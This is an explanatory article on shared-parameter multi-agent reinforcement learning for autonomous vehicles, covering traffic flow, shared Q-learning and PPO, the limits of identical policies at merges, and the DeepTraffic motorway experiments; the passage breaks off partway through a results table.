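# Shared-parameter multi-agent reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles: how cars learn to cooperate in traffic without communicating

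## Traffic, reinforcement learning and cars that share one network

Shared-parameter multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a single neural network to control every machine in a group that shares an environment. Each machine runs its own copy of the network, feeds it readings from its own sensors, and carries out the action it returns. In road traffic, the machines are autonomous vehicles. Researchers train them in simulation by trial and error, scoring them on their own progress or on that of the traffic as a whole, and the cars then drive without sending each other messages. Any cooperation between them, such as one car slowing to let another join its lane, must be learned in training because nobody programs it in.

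### Traffic and its jams

Density is the number of vehicles per kilometre of road, and flow is the number that pass a given point per hour. Flow equals density times average speed, so 20 cars per kilometre moving at 100 km/h give a flow of 2,000 cars per hour, roughly the capacity of one motorway lane. A blog post on merging, *Solving Selfish Merge, again*, gives the same round figure, and a figure as low as 1,000 for a lane of stop-and-go traffic. A jam therefore makes itself worse, because it reduces the road's flow at the hour when most cars arrive.

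Outflow, the number of vehicles leaving a stretch of road per hour, is the natural measure of performance on an open road, where cars enter at one end and leave at the other. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2022) also studies closed roads, where the same cars keep circulating. No cars leave a closed road, so the measure there is average speed.

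A stop-and-go wave can form without any obstacle. One driver brakes a little, the driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, and the disturbance grows as it passes back along the line until cars some way behind come to a halt. A bottleneck, such as a place where four lanes become two, can also cause a capacity drop. *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020) describes how outflow at first rises in step with inflow, but falls suddenly and sharply once inflow passes a critical value. The drop is hysteretic, meaning that easing the inflow back a little does not undo it. The remedy is to keep inflow below the critical value, usually with traffic lights.

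In mixed traffic, the network controls some cars and people drive the rest. The penetration rate is the share of cars that the network controls. At 5 per cent, an average of nineteen human drivers follow each controlled car, and where nobody can change lanes, they all have to slow down when it does.

Experiments rarely use human drivers for those nineteen cars. Simulators use car-following models, formulas that set a vehicle's motion from the gap and the speed of the vehicle ahead. Vinitsky and colleagues use the Krauss model, in which each car drives as fast as the limit allows while keeping enough distance to stop safely if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The Intelligent Driver Model, another standard choice, computes acceleration from the car's speed, the gap, and how quickly the gap is closing. Neither model includes distracted drivers or drivers who try to bully autonomous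 cars, so gains measured with these models are gains only among well-behaved drivers.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a car receives an observation $o_t$ at each time step $t$, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. It then takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the result. In *Transfer Learning versus Multi-agent Learning regarding Distributed Decision-Making in Highway Traffic* (Schutera, Goby and colleagues, 2018), each car has five simple actions: speed up, slow down, move left, move right, or do nothing.

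The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$: the probability of action $a$ on observation $o$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected discounted return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Schutera and colleagues used 0.9, which gives a reward twenty steps away 12 per cent of its full weight. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) used 0.99, which gives it 82 per cent. The choice matters in traffic because the benefits of cooperation arrive late. A car that holds back before a bottleneck changes the outflow only many seconds afterwards.

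The value function $Q(o,a)$ gives the return a car can expect after taking action $a$ on observation $o$ and following the policy from then on. A network that estimates $Q$ well also provides a policy, because the car can choose the action with the highest estimate.

### Several cars at once

Put $N$ such cars on one road and each becomes part of the others' surroundings. Write $s$ for the full state of the traffic. Car $i$ receives only its own observation $o_i$, all the cars act at once, and the next state depends on every action: $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. Each car then receives a reward $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat this problem under its formal name, a partially observable stochastic game. With parameter sharing, every car draws its action from the same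 policy,

$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_i) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N,$$

and the missing subscript on $\theta$ is all that parameter sharing means. Two cars with the same weights still do different things, since one may have an empty lane ahead of it and the other a lorry.

Under a team reward, every controlled car receives the same number, such as the average speed, so $r_1 = \dots = r_N$. An individual reward scores a car on its own progress and safety, which also depend on what other cars do, but it leaves out the car's effect on the traffic behind it. Yan and colleagues note that steering each vehicle towards its top speed is often a poor way to raise speed overall, because of the congestion it causes nearby. Under a team reward, that congestion lowers every car's score. But a team reward also makes credit assignment harder, which is the problem of working out which car's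 action, and which moment, caused a reward. If outflow rises with a hundred controlled cars on the road, you can't tell from the reward alone which car helped.

Having one computer steer every car is impractical because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of cars. *Solving Homogeneous Reinforcement Learning Problems with a Multi-Agent Approach*, an unpublished paper by Kauchak from the early 2000s, illustrates this with a coarse description of a car's surroundings: eight neighbouring positions, each empty or holding a slower, faster or equally fast car, plus whether the car has reached its desired speed. Each car then has 131,072 possible states, however many cars join, while a central controller of 1,000 such cars would face roughly $10^{5000}$.

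The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the cars pool information during training but not on the road. Designs vary in how much they pool. In the simplest, the cars pool only their experience, and each car's observations, actions and rewards are used to update the shared weights. Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, also gave the observations and actions of all the agents to the critic, a separate network that rates actions during training. Their shared policy acts on local observations and the critic is not needed after training, so the agents can still act alone.

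### Weights, rewards and information

Designers decide separately whether the cars share weights, whether they share a reward, and whether they share information while driving. People often confuse these choices, and some older experiments help to distinguish them.

In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto (1995) trained four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, varying only whether the lifts shared one network or each had its own. Both versions used the same team reward, and each lift received the others' positions but not their actions. With passengers heading down to the lobby, the average wait was 14.8 seconds with the shared network and 14.7 with separate ones.

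Kauchak had hundreds of simulated motorway cars update one shared table of values, with rewards based either on each car's own speed and lane changes or on those of all the cars. The individual reward did slightly better. Gupta and colleagues found something similar with deep networks. Rewarding only the agents involved in a success consistently improved learning, even when the results were measured by the whole team's reward. A team reward is therefore not automatically the best way to reach the team's goal, because it depends mostly on what other cars do rather than on the actions of any one car.

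Agents can share information as well as weights and rewards. *Local Communication Protocols for Learning Complex Swarm Behaviors with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) combines one set of weights, one global reward and communication between neighbours. Without communication, agents may share weights, a reward, both or neither.

### "Greedy" and "without communicating"

In everyday speech a greedy driver is a selfish one, and some traffic research uses the word that way. *Traffic Congestion Management as a Learning Agent Coordination Problem* describes agents that greedily serve their own drivers and so make traffic worse for everyone, themselves included. In reinforcement learning a greedy action is only the one with the highest estimated value:

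$$a_i = \arg\max_a Q_\theta(o_i, a)$$

Kauchak uses both senses of "greedy" in the same paper. The "greedy car" follows a hand-written rule and changes lanes to get past slower traffic. The learning cars follow an "ε-greedy" strategy, taking their best-rated action nine times in ten and otherwise exploring by taking a random one.

The formula doesn't specify whose benefit $Q$ measures. Schutera and colleagues trained cars to maximize the average speed of all the cars under the network's control and had them act "individually and in a greedy way". If braking to open a gap raises that average, and the network has learned this, then braking is the greedy action. However, greedy cars don't choose their actions jointly. Eleven cars with five actions each have nearly 49 million combinations of actions, and a planner would search for the best of them. A greedy car chooses its own action without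 knowing what the other ten are choosing.

Cars that drive without communicating send each other no messages, make no joint plans and take no commands from a central computer. Each car can still detect that a neighbour is slowing or leaving a gap, and respond, as human drivers do. Vinitsky and colleagues say that such cars coordinate "only implicitly".

Agents can cooperate much better if they see each other, even when they don't communicate. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of simulated hunters on a grid where it took two to catch a prey. Hunters whose input left out the partner's position learned to head straight for a prey, and failed whenever they picked different ones. When Tan added the partner's position, the hunters learned slowly at first and then did clearly better. On this grid, hunters that also sent each other what they saw did better still.

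A controller that uses only local information can still depend on communication between vehicles. Yan and colleagues, for example, give each car only local information but assume ideal communication to support its decisions.

### Joint training and the copied policy

Researchers can produce a fleet that runs one network in two ways. With a copied policy, which Schutera and colleagues call transfer learning, they train the network with a single controlled car and then install it unchanged in several. With joint training, several controlled cars drive in the same traffic throughout, and all of them train the shared weights. Both methods produce a fleet whose cars have identical weights, use local inputs and exchange no messages, but the networks are trained in different traffic.

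If a single car is trained among simulated human drivers who never make room for merging cars and always give way when merging themselves, and it is rewarded for its own speed, it learns to slow down and wait for a gap when joining a busy motorway from a slip road, and to hold its speed when on the main lane. When two cars running copies of this policy meet at the merge, the one on the main lane holds its speed and the one on the slip road brakes, perhaps to a standstill, because training gave neither a reason to do otherwise.

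In joint training, the same network drives both cars from the start. During exploration, the car on the main lane sometimes eases off, and the other merges without braking. This raises the average speed, so under a team reward the update makes easing off more likely next time. The same weights also learn to go when the other car eases off.

Copies of a policy trained on a single car can still cooperate. That car may learn that leaving a gap spares it hard braking later, and two copies will then merge smoothly without having trained together. If the reward is the average speed of all controlled cars, a car trained alone is rewarded for its own speed. Training several cars together then changes the reward as well as the traffic, so a gain from joint training may come from either.

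### From hunters on a grid to deep networks

Terry and colleagues trace parameter sharing back to Tan. In another of Tan's experiments, two hunters that could each catch prey alone updated a single policy. They learned much faster than two hunters with separate policies, since the shared policy received twice as many updates, but they performed no better in the end. Tan also noted that sharing required communication, because one hunter kept the policy and the other had to send it its sensations and wait for an action. Researchers now avoid this by training in a simulator and giving every machine a finished copy.

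Sałustowicz, Wiering and Schmidhuber (1998), in *Learning Team Strategies*, applied the idea to simulated football with up to eleven players a side. The players on a team shared one policy but behaved differently because their inputs depended on their positions, and the whole team received the reward or punishment for a goal. They argued for sharing because fewer adjustable numbers tend to need fewer training examples, which still holds. However, the learner that relied on estimated values improved slowly and tended to break down after reaching a good level, more so in larger teams.

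Moriarty and Langley applied learning to cars in the same year, in *Learning Cooperative Lane Selection Strategies for Highways* (1998). According to Kauchak, their cars' input included whether each neighbour was following the learned strategy or a selfish hand-written one. Kauchak removed this information and trained in traffic more than twice as dense as any they had tested, with 396 cars on five miles of three-lane road. Learning levelled off within 3,000 simulated seconds, by which time the shared table had received nearly 1.2 million updates.

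In 2017, Chu and Ye and, separately, Gupta and colleagues applied parameter sharing to deep networks. Gupta's group compared a single controller for all agents, separate networks trained side by side, and one shared network, on tasks that included chasing targets across a grid and balancing a long package on a row of two-legged walkers. The single controller generally did worst, and they judged the shared network the easiest to scale, running it with 200 pursuers at once. With a shared network, they wrote, "the control is decentralized but the learning is not." Sharing has since become routine for agents with the same inputs and actions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), a study of a common training algorithm, uses it for all such agents because it makes learning more efficient, while *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective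 Parameter Sharing* (2021) gives each group of similar agents its own network.

Each walker acts on its own observations, so a network trained with a few walkers can be copied unchanged into a larger team. Gupta and colleagues found that it often failed there. They got better results by raising the number of walkers during training, from two up to ten, adding more each time the network performed well enough. The failure may not carry over to traffic, because driving on a motorway requires less exact coordination than keeping a package level across ten walkers.

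## How one network learns from many cars, and what identical cars cannot do

The algorithms that train a single car's network also train a shared one, with small changes. Some learn the value of each action and have the car take the one with the highest value, while others directly adjust the probability of each action.

### Learning the value of each action

Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the value function $Q(o,a)$. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) used a standard version in which all agents share one network, and trained up to 288 agents to reach the same goal on a grid. The same training procedure can be used with cars as the agents.

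At each time step, every car feeds its observation to the network and takes the greedy action, or occasionally a random one. The simulator then advances the traffic. Each car's transition (its observation $o$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next observation $o'$) goes into a replay memory shared by all the cars. Yamaguchi's memory held 100,000 transitions.

The training program then draws a random batch from the memory, 64 transitions in this case, without regard to which car they came from. For each transition it computes a target, an improved guess at what the action was worth:

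$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,Q_{\theta^-}\big(o',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q_\theta(o',a')\big)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the car's run ended with this transition and 0 otherwise. The weights $\theta^-$ are a copy that trails behind $\theta$, moving a thousandth of the way towards it at each update, which keeps the targets from jumping about. The loss measures how far the network's estimates lie from the targets over a batch of $B$ transitions, and the program adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it:

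$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(y_b - Q_\theta(o_b,a_b)\big)^2$$

Yamaguchi used the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less severely than squared error does. Suppose a car received a reward of 0.5 for merging and the network estimates the value of its next situation as 4. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the target is 4.3. If the network's estimate for merging was 3.9, the update raises it for every car in the fleet.

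A car can't compare its options one by one when it can choose any acceleration, so Vinitsky and colleagues used TD3, a relative of Q-learning that trains a second network to output the action with the highest estimated value. All their cars shared this second network too.

### Adjusting the policy directly

A policy-gradient method needs no list of action values. It lets the cars drive for a while, works out which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more likely. With shared weights, the gradient is a sum over cars as well as over time:

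$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t A_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})$$

The advantage $A_{i,t}$ is the return that followed car $i$'s action minus the expected return in that situation. Training adjusts the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

Large steps along this gradient can wreck a policy that was working. PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, guards against this by comparing the new policy with the one that collected the data. It uses the ratio $\rho_{i,t} = \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})\,/\,\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})$ and maximises

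$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_{i,t},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_{i,t}\Big)\right].$$

*Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) states the objective in this shared form. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, the objective stops rewarding the policy for making a good action more likely once that action's probability has grown by 20 per cent.

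Under a team reward, the usual version gives every car the same advantage. If traffic did better than expected, training makes every car's recent actions more likely, including those of cars that obstructed traffic. Helpful actions stand out only over many repetitions, because they coincide with good results more often than other actions do.

### More data, weaker signal

Simulating one second of traffic with $N$ controlled cars produces $N$ times as much experience as simulating it with one. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026), which trains one policy for all the hubs in a freight network, puts the gain at exactly that factor, with no extra simulation. However, the transitions are not independent. Twenty cars stuck in one queue produce similar transitions, so the policy learns less from them than from twenty cars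 in different queues.

A team reward offsets some of this gain. Suppose the reward is the average speed of the $N$ controlled cars, and one car's choice makes that car 1 m/s faster without affecting the others. The average then rises by $1/N$ m/s. With twenty cars that is only 0.05 m/s, and the other nineteen also speed up and slow down for unrelated reasons, which makes the effect hard to detect. Using total speed as the reward doesn't help, because it multiplies both the effect and those fluctuations by $N$.

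If the cars' speeds fluctuate independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average fluctuates by $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Relative to this noise, the car's effect is $\sqrt{N}$ times smaller than it would be under an individual reward, so detecting it takes $N$ times as many samples. A network shared by $N$ cars gets $N$ times as many samples, so twenty cars that learn from their average speed discover a useful action of this kind about as fast as one car that learns from its own. In a jam, where speeds rise and fall together, averaging removes less of the noise and the fleet may learn more slowly.

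A team reward is worth using despite its noise when important actions mostly affect other cars. If a car slows down and so keeps ten controlled cars behind it from losing 1 m/s each, the average speed rises by about $10/N$ m/s, while an individual reward would reflect only the car's own lost speed.

Some team goals require several cars to act together. In the bottleneck that Vinitsky and colleagues simulated, once a jam had formed, one car holding back made almost no difference to the inflow, so the cars had little chance to learn that the jam could clear. If clearing it takes ten cars holding back at the same step, and each independently does so at random one step in ten, all ten will hold back together on average once in ten billion steps.

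### Experience that goes out of date

The replay memory has a weakness that matters little for a car learning alone. From car $i$'s point of view, what happens next depends on what the other cars do:

$$P_i^t(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\theta_t}(a_j\mid o_j)$$

In this formula, $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other controlled cars. The factor $P$ describes how vehicles move and stays fixed, but the weights $\theta_t$ change with every update. All the controlled cars use the same weights, so for any one car, each update changes how all the others drive at once.

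Early in training, when cars on the main lane never eased off, a car might have tried to merge and had to brake hard. The replay memory keeps the bad reward and the bad next observation. Later the main-lane cars learn to make room and merging becomes a good idea, but the old transition still lowers its estimated value. Recomputing the target with the latest weights doesn't fix this, because $r$ and $o'$ were recorded when the main-lane cars still didn't make room.

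A critic that receives all the cars' actions, like the one Chu and Ye used, avoids the problem because $P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ does not depend on any car's policy. But its input grows with the number of cars, and Vinitsky and colleagues had between 20 and 200. They did not correct for the stale samples and were surprised that training still worked. The problem affects PPO less because PPO makes only a few passes over its data before discarding them and collecting more with the new weights.

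Yamaguchi tried to measure the damage by varying the grid size and the density of agents, with 50 random seeds for each combination. On small, sparse grids the agents learned to reach the goal. As either size or density rose, success fell towards zero, and the errors in the value estimates mostly became more erratic. Yamaguchi attributes this mainly to the agents' changing policies, with noise in the updates taking over at high density. But a run counted as successful only if every agent arrived. If each of 256 agents independently arrives 99 per cent of the time, all of them arrive in only 8 per cent of runs. Congestion would also lower success even if nobody's policy changed. The experiment shows that shared Q-learning can fail in dense traffic, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

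### Two identical cars at a merge

Another limit would remain even with unlimited data and no noise. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two cars reach a bottleneck at the same time and each chooses to go or wait. Their shared reward is the outflow from the bottleneck.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | 1 | 2 |
| **Car 1 holds back** | 2 | 0 |

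If both go, they get in each other's way. The best result is for exactly one to go, and it doesn't matter which. (On an open road the game changes, since a car that has left collects no further reward and holding back becomes more attractive.)

Now let both cars run the same network and receive exactly the same observation. They must then go with the same probability $p$. Both go with probability $p^2$, and exactly one goes with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the expected outflow is

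$$p^2\cdot 1 + 2p(1-p)\cdot 2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This reaches its maximum of $4/3$ at $p = 2/3$. Two cars that could act differently would get 2. Cars that always take the greedy action get at most 1, because they can only both go or both hold back.

Greedy cars may not even settle on that. If the other car goes with probability $p$, going is worth $2-p$ and holding back is worth $2p$. When both cars nearly always go, holding back is worth about 2 and going about 1, so both switch to holding back. Going is then worth about 2 and holding back about 0, so both switch again. A replay memory that mixes old and new experience slows the switching, but neither greedy action is stable. Exploration also changes the values of the two actions, because each car learns from traffic that includes the other's random actions.

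At $p = 2/3$ the two options are worth the same, $4/3$ each, so neither car could do better by changing its behaviour alone. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved that this holds whenever interchangeable players share a reward and no small change to their common policy improves the result. In that case, no change by a single player improves it either, however large. If one car could gain by going more often, the team would also gain if every car went very slightly more often, because a small enough shift almost never alters two cars' actions at once. A small change to the common policy would then improve the result, which contradicts the assumption.

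For a fleet, this means that retraining one car cannot raise the team's reward unless at least one other car also changes. The theorem assumes that a policy can shift a small amount of probability to any single action, and Emmons and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't carry over directly to the bell-shaped distributions that many continuous controllers use.

Their second result is that a policy that relies on chance, as this one does, is unstable once the players are free to differ, except in some degenerate cases. If one car drifts to going 70 per cent of the time, the other does better by holding back, the first then does better by always going, and the pair arrives at 2. Cars with separate weights can drift apart like this, but cars with shared weights can't, because any change to one changes both. In randomly generated games with two to five players, the best common policy relied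 on chance in 36 to 60 per cent of cases.

### How a small difference breaks the tie

Two cars on a real road hardly ever receive exactly the same observation. One is a metre closer to the merge, or slightly faster, and a network that receives both cars' positions can learn a rule such as "go if you are closer". Both cars run the same rule and get opposite answers. If car 1 goes with probability $p_1$ and car 2 with probability $p_2$, the expected outflow is

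$$2p_1 + 2p_2 - 3p_1p_2,$$

which reaches 2 when $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$. The cars need no messages and no chance for this, but they do need to observe the difference. A car that receives only its own distance to the merge cannot tell whether it is the closer one.

The cars also need to judge the order correctly. If each car independently mistakes the order with probability $e$, the expected outflow falls to $2 - 3e(1-e)$. With an error rate of one in ten, it is 1.73. If the sensors can't tell the cars apart at all, $e$ is one half and the outflow is 1.25, slightly worse than the best coin toss.

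Cars approaching a merge also choose many times a second, and a single moment of choosing differently puts one of them ahead. At $p = 2/3$ they make the same choice with probability $5/9$, so the chance that they are still level after five independent choices is about 5 per cent. Once one car is ahead, their positions determine which goes first. Two greedy cars in a noiseless simulator, however, can keep making the same choices indefinitely.

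*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) tested this more generally in simulated tasks, including tag and football. It compared teams whose members could learn different behaviour with teams whose members had identical networks. The first group's advantage disappeared as the agents received richer observations, because agents with identical networks could then behave differently.

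They also worked out which team rewards favour agents that behave differently from one another. Their agents divide effort among several tasks. If each task's score is the average effort put into it, and the reward is the average score, a team of specialists does no better than a team of generalists. If each task's score is instead the highest effort any one agent puts into it, specialists do better, by half of the maximum reward when there are two tasks. The theorems assume that extra effort never lowers a score, so they don't cover the two-car merge game, where a second car going cuts the outflow from 2 to 1.

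### How much a shared policy can lose

The two identical cars lose a third of the possible outflow. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which the loss grows exponentially with the number of agents. An even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1, once, with nothing to observe. The team receives 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise.

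Agents with separate policies can learn their parts and always receive 1. Agents with a shared policy must all choose 0 with the same probability $q$, so their expected reward is $2q^{n/2}(1-q)^{n/2}$. This is highest at $q = 1/2$, which gives

$$\frac{J^*_{\text{share}}}{J^*} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

With two agents the shared policy gets half of what is possible. With ten it gets 1/512.

The loss is so steep because only two of the $2^n$ combinations earn a reward. In traffic it rarely matters which cars give way, as long as enough of them do. If any even split counted as a success, ten agents tossing coins would succeed 25 per cent of the time, and a hundred would succeed 8 per cent. Cars also have observations to act on. The theorem therefore proves that parameter sharing has no general guarantee, but it gives little indication of how much a fleet on a motorway would lose.

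Sharing weights helps in some experiments and hurts in others. Kuba and colleagues trained simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, and found that sharing weights led to worse final policies, more so with six agents than with two. But those agents had different jobs, such as controlling a front leg or a hind leg. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, also found that sharing hurt performance on such robots. It helped on tasks where all the agents do much the same thing, such as gathering food or fighting as a squad in the game StarCraft. On those tasks, the fully shared network beat separate ones because it learned more from the same amount of experience. Cars on one road are more like the members of a squad than the legs of a robot, because their jobs are similar.

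### Identifiers and partial sharing

The simplest remedy is to include the car's identity in its observation, usually as a one-hot vector of $N$ numbers with a 1 in place $i$ for car $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Two cars in identical positions then have different inputs, so the network can learn that car 1 goes and car 2 waits.

The vector ties the policy to a fleet of exactly $N$ cars. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a dilemma because identifiers stabilize training but prevent the policy from working on a network of a different size. A label like "car 7" also has no fixed meaning on a road that cars constantly enter and leave. A label for the car's role, such as whether it is on the slip road or the main lane, avoids both problems but can't distinguish two cars in the same role.

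It isn't settled whether identifiers always stabilize training. When Yamaguchi removed them from the grid agents, the value errors became small and constant, but the coordinated behaviour on sparse grids disappeared. The identifiers seem to have made both the cooperation and the instability possible in that experiment.

Partial sharing gives each agent some weights of its own. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how much agents differ at intervals during training and regroups them, with one network per group. *Prism* keeps a single network but lets each agent use it differently. It writes each weight matrix as

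$$W = U\,\operatorname{diag}(s)\,V^{\top},$$

a sum of simple patterns, held in $U$ and $V$, with strengths $s$. All the agents share the patterns and some of the strengths. Each agent learns a mask that turns the remaining strengths down or off, and a term in the training objective rewards agents for having different masks.

Masking strengths requires storing far fewer numbers than masking weights. For a 64-by-64 matrix and a hundred agents, giving each agent a mask over every weight brings the total to about 414,000 numbers, compared with about 14,700 for *Prism* and 4,096 for a plain shared matrix. With 1,024 agents, the agent-specific parts made up 15 per cent of the whole model in *Prism* and 99.9 per cent in Kaleidoscope, an earlier method that masks individual weights. *Prism* matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks, although designers must tune the proportion of shared strengths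 for each task. Kim and colleagues tested it only with algorithms that use a replay memory, and not on driving. Each mask belongs to a particular agent, so a car that joins the fleet after training has no mask, just as it would have no identifier.

### When each car's gain is a common gain

Cars with individual rewards can pull shared weights in different directions. One car's experience favours pushing in, its neighbour's favours keeping others out, and the update adds the two together. In a Markov potential game this conflict doesn't arise. There is a single function $\Phi$, the potential, such that whenever one car alone changes its policy, its own expected return $J_i$ changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. It follows that

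$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta) = \nabla_{\theta_i}\Phi(\theta).$$

Each car then increases $\Phi$ by following its own gradient, and if the steps are small enough, the cars move towards an equilibrium in which no car can gain by changing only its own policy.

*Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) gives conditions under which driving is a Markov potential game. A car's reward may include terms that concern only itself, such as keeping to 15 m/s and avoiding hard acceleration. It may also include terms for pairs of cars, such as a penalty for getting too close, provided that both cars receive the same penalty. The potential is the sum of all the cars' own terms, with each pair's term counted once. The cars learn to increase this shared potential, which is not the same as average speed. If a car's reward for its own speed ignores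 the delay it causes to cars behind, the car does not learn to account for that delay.

The conditions also require that each car's motion depend only on its own controls, which holds physically. But the proof also assumes that the other cars' trajectories stay the same when one car changes its policy, which is false if the cars react to each other. If one car brakes later and its neighbour brakes in response, the neighbour's comfort suffers and $\Phi$ falls, but the first car's own terms may not reflect that loss. The equality is therefore at best approximate for Yan and Liu's cars, which observe the vehicles ahead and behind, and for any others that coordinate by watching each other. The shared network still has a common objective, because Yan and Liu train it on $\Phi$ directly, but a single car might be able to do better by deviating.

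Step size matters even when all the agents have the same reward. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose a number and both receive the product as their reward. One chooses around −0.25 and the other around 0.25, for an expected reward of −0.06. Either agent could make the product positive by crossing zero alone. If both cross at once, with steps of 1, they end up at 0.75 and −0.75, and the reward falls to −0.56. Small steps would have raised the reward. To avoid this problem, Kuba and colleagues give the agents separate weights and update one agent at a time, so that each takes account of the changes already made.

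Yan and Liu tested their network with nine cars, one of which had to merge from a slip road among the other eight. They gave the network a lane flag and a one-hot index to tell the cars apart. They compared it with a policy trained for the merging car alone, with the same reward, among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Over 500 simulated merges, neither policy crashed when the other cars reacted, and each crashed about 15 times when the other cars held a constant speed. The jointly trained policy drove far more smoothly. When the other cars also ran the jointly trained network, its average acceleration was 0.5 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² for the policy trained alone. It was also slower. Among Intelligent Driver Model cars, it drove at 5.7 m/s, compared with 9.7 m/s for the other policy.

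In 100 merges based on traffic recorded on the I-80 motorway in California, the jointly trained policy had no collisions and the other policy averaged 3.6. Joint training made the merging car safer there, but these figures cover only that car and don't show whether traffic as a whole moved faster. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu, 2026) has since used the same nine-car merge to train starting weights that adapt to new traffic within a few gradient steps. These weights adapted faster than networks with ordinary joint pretraining.

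## A simulated motorway: copying one car's network against training up to eleven cars together

Yan and Liu judged joint training by how well one merging car drove. Eight years earlier, Schutera and colleagues had measured whole fleets of up to eleven cars, all running the same network on a simulated motorway. Larger fleets drove faster whether the cars copied one car's policy or trained together, and joint training did slightly better. But the difference between the two methods is small enough to be due to chance in training, and the rise in speed may have a simpler explanation than cooperation.

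### MIT's DeepTraffic

The simulated motorway was DeepTraffic, a browser game that MIT built for a course on deep learning for self-driving cars. Players choose the settings of a deep Q-learning program, such as the size of the network and how far ahead the car can see, then train the network and submit it for scoring. *DeepTraffic* (Fridman, Terwilliger and Jenik, 2018) reports 24,013 submissions and 96.6 years of simulation.

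The road has seven lanes and always holds 20 cars. The game divides it into a grid of 7 by 70 cells, and each car is one cell wide and four cells long. The view follows one car, the ego vehicle. Any other car that leaves the view at one end reappears at the other, in a random lane and at a random speed. A jam therefore can't grow longer than the 70 cells in view, and the game captures little of the harm a car does by delaying a long line of traffic behind it.

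The network controls between one and eleven of the cars. The game sets the speed of these cars to 80 mph and the speed of the others, which choose their actions at random, to 65 mph. Every 30 frames, each controlled car chooses one of five actions for speed and lane. Its input is a rectangle of cells around it. An occupied cell contains that car's speed, and an empty cell contains 80, the speed a car could reach there.

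A safety system overrides the network when there is a risk of a crash. A car exactly four cells behind another matches the speed of the car ahead, and a car that gets closer slows to half that speed. A car can change lanes only if eleven cells in the next lane are free: the four beside it, one behind and six ahead. These rules make collisions impossible, so the network only has to learn to drive fast.

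On this road, cooperation would mostly mean opening up those eleven cells for a neighbour stuck behind a slow car, but the network has little information to help it do so. The cars have no indicators, and Schutera and colleagues gave the network no memory of earlier moments, because Fridman and colleagues had found that networks without one scored best. A single snapshot of speeds doesn't show whether a neighbour is about to change lanes. The grid also doesn't mark which cars run the network, so a controlled car stuck at 65 mph looks the same as a random one at that speed, even though only the controlled car's speed counts towards the score.

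### Finding a good driver

Before comparing the two training methods, Schutera and colleagues searched for settings that made a single controlled car fast. They first tried 15 random combinations, and with the best of these the car averaged 64.13 mph. They then put the five best through six generations of an evolutionary algorithm, which makes new combinations by mixing the settings of two parents or changing some at random, then trains and scores a network for each. Their algorithm was elitist, meaning that it always kept the best parent, which makes the search quick but explores fewer alternatives.

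| Average speed (mph) | Worst of five | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best random combinations | 60.27 | 62.55 | 64.13 |
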